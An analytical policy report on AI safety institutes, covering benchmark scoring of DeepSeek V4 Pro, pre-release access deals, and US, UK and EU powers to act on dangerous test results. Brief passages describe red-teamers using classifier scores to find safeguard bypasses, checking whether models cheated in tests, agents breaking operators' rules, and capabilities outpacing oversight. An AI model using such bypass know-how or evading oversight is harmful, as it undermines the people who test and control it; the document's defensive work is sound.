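CAISI calculated the overall scores using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results, then scaled ability so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of success are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5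 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 75%.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI also found that it cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs.

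An agency that promotes American AI has an obvious interest in such a result, but CAISI took some sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also published the finding on cost, even though that finding could help DeepSeek win customers.

The size of the gap still depends heavily on a few tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, came within five points on two others, and trailed by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built the hacking test and PortBench, and it estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. It also weighted the five subject areas equally, so the three mathematics tests, where DeepSeek did well, together count for only a fifth of the total.

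DeepSeek's model may have seen some of the public questions in training, in which case the secret tests would measure its ability more accurately. But CAISI's tests may also happen to suit American models, and outsiders can't rule this out while PortBench remains secret. AISI's tests put the same model four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, which suggests that the gap is real, though perhaps smaller in that field. Having another country's institute run PortBench would be a stronger check.

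The choice of which models to grade in public is harder to defend. In NIST's list of the centre's news up to June 2026, the only model evaluations since the renaming are of DeepSeek's models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. American developers receive their results confidentially. A practical reason for this is that developers can refuse to share unreleased models, whereas anyone can test a downloadable one. But a buyer who reads only what the centre publishes will learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

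### A British assurance industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that Britain's AISI should support a domestic assurance industry, made up of companies that check AI, partly because AISI can no longer take early access to American models for granted.

AISI would start with Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Several other institutes already use it, and CAISI ran part of its DeepSeek evaluation on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new firms and give British ones an advantage because they could work closely with its makers. AISI would also help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses testing and certification bodies, could then certify firms that meet those requirements.

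The hoped-for market is large but very uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections for 2030 of up to $276 billion worldwide and nearly £20 billion a year for Britain. Their source for the British figure, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), gives £18.8 billion by 2035, and only if barriers to AI adoption fall. The British industry was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion by 2035, or by more than 60% a year to reach it by 2030. *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, published by the government's technology department, DSIT, ten months before the roadmap, had projected £6.53 billion for 2035. Because the forecast nearly tripled in that time, it is a weak basis for deciding how many people an institute should hire.

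The government's roadmap also argues that it is too early to accredit firms or certify their methods, because experts are still working out what good practice is. It cites an estimate that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Certifying firms that use such tools would help them sell poor checks. The government prefers to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance workers need. AISI could contribute to that now by publishing examples of good and bad evaluations.

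Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They say it should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services, and they expect that running fewer pre-release tests would free some staff. But their plan would also add software support, work on government purchasing and new research. The engineers who know Inspect best are probably also the ones AISI needs when a new model arrives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate for the plan to go ahead. Ministers should decide at the same time which existing work will stop.

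### Can a promoter check its own industry?

The main objection to this mission is that an institute responsible for an industry's success will judge it leniently. Staff can do this without falsifying anything, by testing an American model for the risks it handles well or leaving an awkward report unpublished. AP reports that critics of the American centre's new ties to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry.

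Supporters can point out that an industry also needs strict tests. If an American medical assistant gives dangerous advice in a foreign hospital, other hospitals may stop buying American products. This argument holds when the customer notices the fault and is harmed by it, but it is weaker for misuse, because a company can keep selling a model that helps criminals attack other people.

Testing and standards work can also improve each other. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, published in October 2026, for developers whose agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The centre, by then called CAISSI, drew on its own experience of testing frontier models safely. A standards body without testers would have had to rely more on the companies for this knowledge.

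One remedy is to put promotion and testing in separate teams. NIST has separate teams for standards and testing, but both have promotional goals. Its Information Technology Laboratory does much of the standards work and aims for the United States to "dominate" technical standards, while CAISI has led the testing of frontier models and has adoption as its first focus area. For the separation to help, the testers' managers must not also be responsible for increasing sales.

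Published methods are a better safeguard against a wrong score. Because CAISI explained how it tested DeepSeek's model, readers can see how much the result depends on three benchmarks. But readers can't use a published method to find tests that nobody ran or reports that nobody released.

NIST can also appeal to its long tradition in metrology, the science of measurement. Its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, was part of the Commerce Department, as the centre is now, and its history is both encouraging and cautionary. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, the Bureau normally tested commercial products only when a regulator or government buyer asked, and it avoided naming brands in public.

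The Bureau made an exception in 1942 for a waterproof paint called Aquella. After a few weeks, it rated two of four painted walls "excellent" and the other two "good". By the following June, three were "good" and one was "poor". New York City approved the paint based on the first report, and a city board published that report in full without the later results. When the Bureau's director sent a letter of correction to more than 20,000 people who had asked about the paint, the commerce secretary retracted it.

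A more serious dispute followed over AD-X2, a powder whose maker claimed it could revive car batteries. The Bureau found it useless. In March 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. History Today's *AD-X2* quotes Weeks's complaint that the Bureau's scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place", by which he meant satisfied customers. According to American Quarterly's *Beyond The Page*, scientists protested, many of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign, and Astin was securely back in his post by the autumn.

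The Bureau's measurements held up in both disputes, so the tradition offers some protection. But it did not stop a commerce secretary from siding with a manufacturer, and Astin needed the support of scientists across the country to get his job back. Outsiders can't defend findings they haven't seen, so a small AI institute that keeps many of its results confidential may find it harder to attract such support.

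The Bureau's old rule would suit part of an institute's work today. A purchasing agency or regulator could ask for a test, the institute could run it, and the agency that asked could decide what to do with the results. When the institute publishes scores for named products, it should apply the same rules to domestic and foreign ones.

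## Getting access to models before release

An institute can test a ministry's benefits assistant or a downloadable model without asking the developer. It needs an agreement with the developer to test an unreleased frontier model, because the model runs on the developer's own computers. The terms of that agreement limit what the institute can learn from its tests.

### What an access agreement has to settle

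Developers may keep training a model until shortly before launch. If testers receive a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, the public may get a model that is more capable or better defended than the one they tested. An agreement can require the developer to list any later changes and give the testers a few days with the final version to repeat their most important tests.

The length of access determines which tests an institute can run. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), even a round of automated testing can take two weeks, including checking. An institute that gets ten days can report scores but will have little time to find out why the model failed.

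Testers need the model both with and without its safeguards. If an institute has only the protected version, it can't easily tell whether the model lacks a skill or the safeguards are blocking its use.

Testers also benefit from knowing how the safeguards work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the scores from its classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a text is dangerous. If a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, a tester whose two blocked attempts scored 0.9 and 0.6 knows that the second came closer and is the one to build on. Without the scores, the tester would know only that both failed. The scores speed up the search for weaknesses, but real attackers don't see them, so the time testers take is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need. To estimate that, an institute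 should have a second team work without the scores. The AI Security Institute also credits the non-public tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it.

Testers need full records of each run to check whether the model cheated. They also need enough computing power. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack can use a billion tokens in total, which would take ten days under a limit of 100 million tokens a day.

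The institute's test questions need protection too. They pass through the developer's computers, and a developer that keeps them could train its next model on them, even by accident. The agreement should forbid this and specify who at the company may read the records. It should also list the ministries and foreign governments that will receive the results, since a developer has reason to share less if it doesn't know who will see its secrets.

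Finally, the agreement has to specify what the institute may publish. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious faults in four. If developers can veto publication and those responsible for the four faulty models do so, the public sees only the six reassuring reports. A fairer rule would give the developer a fixed period to correct errors in the report and ask for the removal of dangerous details, but no power to block publication.

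### Voluntary access in the United States

The US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, they were memoranda of understanding that let the centre use new models before and after public release. In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

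President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives security agencies a leading part. Under the order, agencies must build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

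Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still complies with the order. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in industry had wanted 14. By AISI's estimates, 30 days is enough for a round of automated testing and a closer study, but not for extended work with outside experts.

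The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it, and any early testing of it would depend on CAISI's separate agreements.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as voluntary in form with mandatory implications, and the government soon showed how much pressure it could apply by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, recounts that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last controls 18 days later,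 after private negotiations.

The department relied on export control law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls this use novel because it treated giving someone access to a model as an export. The same analysis cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The controls were therefore not simply a punishment for refusing tests. But a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme now knows that the government can restrict its product at short notice.

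### An unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. A White House official told Semafor that they had finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Semafor expected the scheme to resemble the testing already under way. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the scheme.

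The secrecy appears to cover much more than test questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that outsiders won't learn the criteria, which companies are covered, or who the trusted partners are. Who has seen the rules also matters commercially. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and a coalition from left and right asked for the framework to be published.

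The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a partial defence of this secrecy, arguing that the scheme's real use is to give the US government a head start on what new models can do, including in cyber operations that it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide the tests and many of the results, but a weaker one for hiding the length of access, the confidentiality rules or the dispute procedure. An attacker could do little with those details, and a small developer needs them to decide whether to join.

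The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, as of early November, the White House had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project. The non-profit had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Britain's access in September and October 2026

Until that summer, AISI had some of the best pre-release access of any tester. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

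On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI was left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, explaining that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

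De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). This is a reasonable point about capabilities, because rival developers often reach similar levels within months. But the strength of safeguards depends mainly on each developer's effort, so a test of Astra is little evidence of how well Mythos 5.1 resists misuse.

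On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. It isn't clear whether the White House made the request before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

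The request was for a delay, but a delay can have much the same effect as a refusal. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch and the US government takes the first 30 days, British testers have 12 days left, enough for a round of automated tests and little more.

According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the United States had reversed its position. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland.

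Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and the public statements don't show whether AISI has since tested that model. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which the reports of the White House request had not mentioned. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. They rarely discuss AISI's access. When asked in January which developers had given AISI early access, the government replied that it gives no running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

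Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg, in remarks carried by NDTV Profit, that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Five ways to make access more secure

An institute has several ways to reduce its dependence on a developer's goodwill, but most of them also depend on the developer's home government.

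| Remedy | Who can use it | Cost in goodwill | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | A state with authority over the developer | High, especially if the law is vague | The developer gives the minimum, or its home government forbids access |
| Access as a condition of sale | Governments with large markets or budgets | Moderate | The developer does without the customer or sells there later |
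| Agreement between allies | Governments that trust each other, if one has access | Low with developers | The ally changes its policy or shares only conclusions |
| Evaluators inside companies | Institutes with staff to spare and a willing host | Low while it is voluntary | The company limits what they see or ends the arrangement |
| Testing released or open-weight models | Almost anyone | Very low | Results come after release, and some models never go on general sale |

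**A legal right of access** would stop developers from refusing access whenever a test was inconvenient. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told The Times that the British government would make the existing voluntary agreements mandatory, as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports. Testing was still voluntary that October, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British safeguards.

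Such a law would not have solved that September's problem if the White House had been determined to block access. Under the June export controls, Anthropic needed a US licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5. A British law could have required the company to hand over the model while American law forbade it. A legal right to access is therefore most reliable in the country where the developer is based, which for most leading Western models is the United States.

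A law also can't easily compel the kind of help that improves tests. Anthropic says it keeps in daily contact with government testers during critical phases, but a developer forced to cooperate could supply the model and answer every question through its lawyers. The law could guarantee a minimum, such as the final version of the model, full records and three weeks of access, while a voluntary agreement covers further help.

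**Access as a condition of sale** means that a government requires access to a model before buying it or allowing it onto the country's market. This works only if those sales matter enough to the developer. Suppose a developer earns £100 million a month worldwide from a new model, of which British public bodies pay £1 million. It is unlikely to delay the global launch by a month to keep those contracts. It would probably launch elsewhere on time and sell to the British public bodies a month later, so British testers would see the model before British officials used it but after attackers abroad could use it.

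**Agreements between allies** use up little goodwill with developers because governments negotiate them. Britain and Canada renewed theirs in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* lists plans for closer information sharing, including through Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and says the two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This could spare each country some duplicated work. But neither government can order an American company to open its models, so the agreement can only share access that one of them already has. An agreement with Washington could create new access, though the events of September showed how quickly American policy can change.

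**Placing evaluators inside companies** would let them follow a model through training and see how the developer uses it internally, which a test in the last few weeks can miss. Placing three evaluators at each of the five companies with US agreements would take fifteen people, or up to 15% of AISI's technical staff. Evaluators might also become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, so an institute should rotate them and have someone at headquarters review their findings. The export controls in June would still have applied to a British evaluator working in San Francisco, because they covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees until the department exempted them two weeks later.

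**Testing released models** is the easiest remedy. An institute can download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, remove its safeguards and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. It can buy access to a closed model like any other customer, but the safeguards stay on and the developer may change the model during the test. Open models lag some months behind closed ones, so testing them reveals less about what is coming. An institute may also be unable to buy access at launch, as AISI would have been with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially made available only to a set of US organisations.

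A country without a frontier developer would probably do best to set a modest legal minimum for access, make agreements with allies, and keep a team that can test released models at short notice. The team is the only part that no foreign government can withdraw, at least for open models.

### What each mission loses

Late access does the most harm to a frontier-risk mission. If testing takes three weeks, an institute with four weeks of early access can warn the developer a week before launch. If it gets the model on launch day, its warning comes three weeks after the public, including attackers, started using the model. The developer can still fix a closed model then, but it can't recall an open one that people have already copied. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations. The main benefit of early access is that developers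 can fix such faults before anyone exploits them.

An institute with a security mission loses less without access to models before release. Staff who study crime can often work with public tools. Cyber defence staff lose some warning time, but they can still use reports of real attacks and tests of open models.

Human-centred work can continue almost unchanged without pre-release access, because it depends more on cooperation from a benefits office than from a frontier developer. The institute may still need the supplier's help to explain a fault, but it can measure wrongly refused benefit claims without that help.

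Standards staff can also develop most of their methods on released models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest research on ways to verify claims about AI and to trace what agents do, neither of which requires access to models before release. Losing that access would still harm standards work, but more slowly and in ways that are harder to measure. People who write guidance on testing frontier models need recent experience of testing them, and some of AISI's specialists probably accept a government salary partly because the job lets them work with models that few others have seen.

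## Deciding who acts on a bad test result

Early access gives an institute time to warn people, but someone else usually has to decide how to respond. An invented case illustrates how much depends on who makes that decision.

A developer plans to launch a model in ten days. Under the institute's risk threshold for biological misuse, the model needs stronger safeguards before release if it answers a beginner's requests with a workable plan for a hazardous procedure in more than 20% of attempts. In the institute's test, it does so in 27 of 90 attempts, or 30% (exact 95% interval 21–41%), so it has very probably crossed the threshold. The developer's own test found workable plans in 15 of 100 attempts, and the developer believes the model is safe to release. If both teams were measuring the same thing, luck would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred times, so they probably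 set up the model or graded the plans differently.

The developer could build better filters in 21 days, and the institute would need another seven to test them. The launch would then be 18 days late. If the model earns £100 million a month, the delay costs about £60 million.

### Britain: the developer decides

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would report the result to the developer and ministers on the first day. British law wouldn't then require the developer to delay the release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or prevent a release they consider unacceptable, and that AISI has no statutory power.

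This follows from government policy. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions, as Parallel Parliament records. Regulation at the point of use works for a bank's lending software because the bank has a regulator, but no regulator supervises someone planning a biological attack at home.

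Ministers could still call the company's chief executive, alert the police and health services, or threaten to legislate. That might well be enough, since developers told MPs in autumn 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law. But the same hearings showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its systems meet it. A developer with a 15% result could therefore launch on day ten and sincerely believe it had kept its promise.

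It would also have a financial incentive to launch. Suppose that releasing the model on time adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that costs society £1 trillion. The expected harm is £100 million, so an 18-day delay costing £60 million is worthwhile for society. But a company worth £200 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from an attack is at most £20 million. If it considered only money, it would launch. These figures are invented and real developers have other motives too, but a pandemic could easily cost more than any company can pay. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which would reduce the developer's expected loss further.

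Westminster Brief reports that in June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. That finding gave AISI no power to stop the model, which was unavailable worldwide at the time only because of the American export controls.

### An American evaluator that may not regulate

H.R. 9363, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the US centre, now called CAISSI, evaluate models but would not allow it to regulate. If the bill became law, the centre could give the developer its 30% result and explain how it reached that figure. The developer would still decide whether to launch on day ten.

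A congressional ban on regulating lets developers show the centre a weakness without worrying that it will block their launch. But the ban doesn't protect them from the rest of the government. The Commerce Department could receive the same result and impose export controls, as it did in June. Officials would then be deciding under a law written for another purpose, with no agreed threshold for AI.

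State governments may also step in. An expert panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This is only a recommendation, and in the invented case no system has gone wrong yet.

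### Thirty days with the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would leave the decision largely to the National Security Agency (NSA). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

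The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Suppose the developer in the invented case submitted its model 20 days ago, so the first 30 days end on launch day. The NSA finds the problem now, extends the review and recommends better filters. The review can last until day 40, which gives the developer enough time to build and test the filters, and the developer releases the model on day 28.

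The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but a staff shortage can then lead to the release of a dangerous model. If six developers submit models in the same month and the NSA has enough biologists to review four, the other two may launch without a finished review. The NSA would probably have to borrow those biologists from other agencies, because its own expertise is mainly in intelligence and cyber security.

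Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason for the government to do some of the testing, but it doesn't explain why an intelligence agency should also decide on releases. The NSA might want to use a model's hacking skills itself, which would make it an awkward judge of whether everyone else should get the model.

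Neither American bill is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. The existing federal scheme is voluntary.

### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act of 2024. Its enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. The provisions that matter most here are:

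- Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks, which include severe harm to public health and safety.
- Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information.
- Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model and to require access for that purpose.
- Article 93 allows it to request better safeguards, restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
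- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the developer in the invented case has a turnover of £10 billion a year, the largest possible fine is £300 million, or five times what the delay would cost. That gives the developer a financial reason to delay, provided it thinks a fine is likely. But before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and hear the developer's side. The developer can then go to court. A fine might arrive a year or more after the launch.

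Ten days would probably be too short for a full formal procedure. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This would be the quickest route if the developer was willing. An unwilling developer could argue that the Act mainly concerns models already on the European market, so the Commission has no authority to hold back an unreleased one. Even a successful order would apply only in the EU. The developer could launch in the United States on day ten, and an attacker in Europe might find a way to use the model.

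| Design | Legal status | Who decides on the launch | Likely launch in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Current practice, with no statute | The developer | Day 10, unless the developer chooses to wait |
| H.R. 9363 | Proposal | The developer, unless another agency steps in | Day 10, unless the developer chooses to wait |
| American AI Security Act | Proposal | The NSA, if it meets its deadline | Day 28 |
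| EU AI Act | In force | The developer at first, but the Commission can intervene | Day 28 in the EU if the AI Office acts in time |

### Ten gaps in British safeguards

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a different arrangement for Britain. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October, where former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, and AISI appeared on the last panel with senior officials.

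The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. The committee writes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ", which is the situation in the invented case. The report lists ten gaps, and each would affect the case.

| Gap in British safeguards | Effect in the invented case |
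|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | The institute's 20% limit has no legal force |
| No statutory access to models | The developer could have refused the test |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The developer can rely on its own 15% result |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Company staff can keep using the model whatever happens to the launch |
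| No safety evidence required before release | The developer doesn't have to show that its filters work |
| No mandatory incident reporting | If an early customer gets dangerous help, the company can keep quiet |
| No power to restrict or halt release | Nobody in Britain can order a delay |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | If the developer lets people download the model, nobody can recall it |
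| Inadequate liability and redress | Victims may struggle to get compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who objects to the launch may be risking their career |

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. According to SCL, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. A significant change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment.

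The argument for leaving the limit to ministers is that science can't set it. AISI can estimate that a model produces a workable plan 30% of the time. Whether the limit should be 20% depends on how much delay and lost benefit people will accept for a little more safety, and voters can remove a minister who gets that wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give officials more of this responsibility, through a single AI regulator that both sets and enforces policy.

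Under the Commons committee's plan, ministers would have set the 20% limit long before the test. AISI would send its result to the regulator on the first day, and the regulator would ask the developer to explain why its own figure was lower. The regulator could delay the launch if the explanation was poor.

The new regulator would need staff who understood why two competent teams got 30% and 15%. Britain has few such people, and many of them already work at AISI. If the regulator hired ten of AISI's hundred or so technical staff, AISI would have to drop some of its tests. If it hired none, it would depend on AISI to interpret the result as well as produce it, so the two bodies would be only partly separate.

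The committee also acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model out of Britain, but it couldn't stop its launch elsewhere. The committee therefore wants ministers to set objectives for international cooperation on high-risk releases within three months, although it says domestic safeguards shouldn't wait for a treaty.

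Before the report, the government had avoided committing itself. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Eleven days after the committee's report, AISI's letter to Andy Burnham about self-improving AI tested the existing arrangement. AISI told him that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

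Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports, and asked AISI to publish it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street sets out his plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, based on four principles:

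- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not order them to do anything. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that the world couldn't wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, but the measures he announced included no new legal duty on frontier developers in the meantime.

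On the Monday that Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The timing suggests that political attention might have contributed, but nobody has shown that the letter or Burnham's call caused the delay. Anthropic made the decision itself, and the decision didn't bind its competitors.

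The episode is good evidence that a technical institute can get a prime minister's attention without legal powers. It is weaker evidence about the invented case, because the letter described an industry-wide trend rather than a fault in one model. A regulator would also have struggled to act on the letter, since no company had crossed a defined threshold. A body that could halt development might have been slower to write it. Its lawyers would have asked why it was telling the prime minister that control might fail when it had taken no action against any company. They would also have asked whether a developer could use the words "highly uncertain" against it in court.

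### Should the tester also be the regulator?

One argument for having the same body run tests and act on the results is that it saves time. If only ten days are available, a regulator that needs five to understand another organisation's test has used half of them. Testers who can act on their own results don't have to explain them to anyone first. They also know which parts of the result are solid and which depend on a doubtful assumption, details that are easy to lose in a summary.

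A small country may not have enough specialists for two organisations. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise. The article goes much further than the Commons committee, proposing that AISI enforce a ban on pursuing superintelligence (AI smarter than humans). But its point about expertise also applies to more modest laws.

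Legal powers would also make an institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. Depending on that goodwill can affect a tester's judgment, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Newsom's experts suggest having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who checks them. AISI has public funding, but it faces some of the same pressure as long as developers can choose whether to give it access.

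The main drawback of combining the jobs is that developers would share less. At present, a developer may show AISI a half-finished safeguard and ask for help breaking it. If AISI could use what it learned to stop a launch, the company's lawyers would want to read every message first. AISI might then have a right to access the model but know less about how its safeguards work.

Legal caution could also make the tests worse at detecting danger. In the invented case, 27 successes in 90 attempts are just enough to put the whole 95% interval above 20%. With 26, the lower end would fall to 19.8%. A developer that stood to lose £60 million would dispute that one extra success. To be safer in court, the institute might insist on a 99% interval, which would require 29 successes. A model with a true rate of 30% would fail the original test about 54% of the time but the stricter one only about 36%.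 The stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous models. More attempts would help with both problems, if the institute had time for them.

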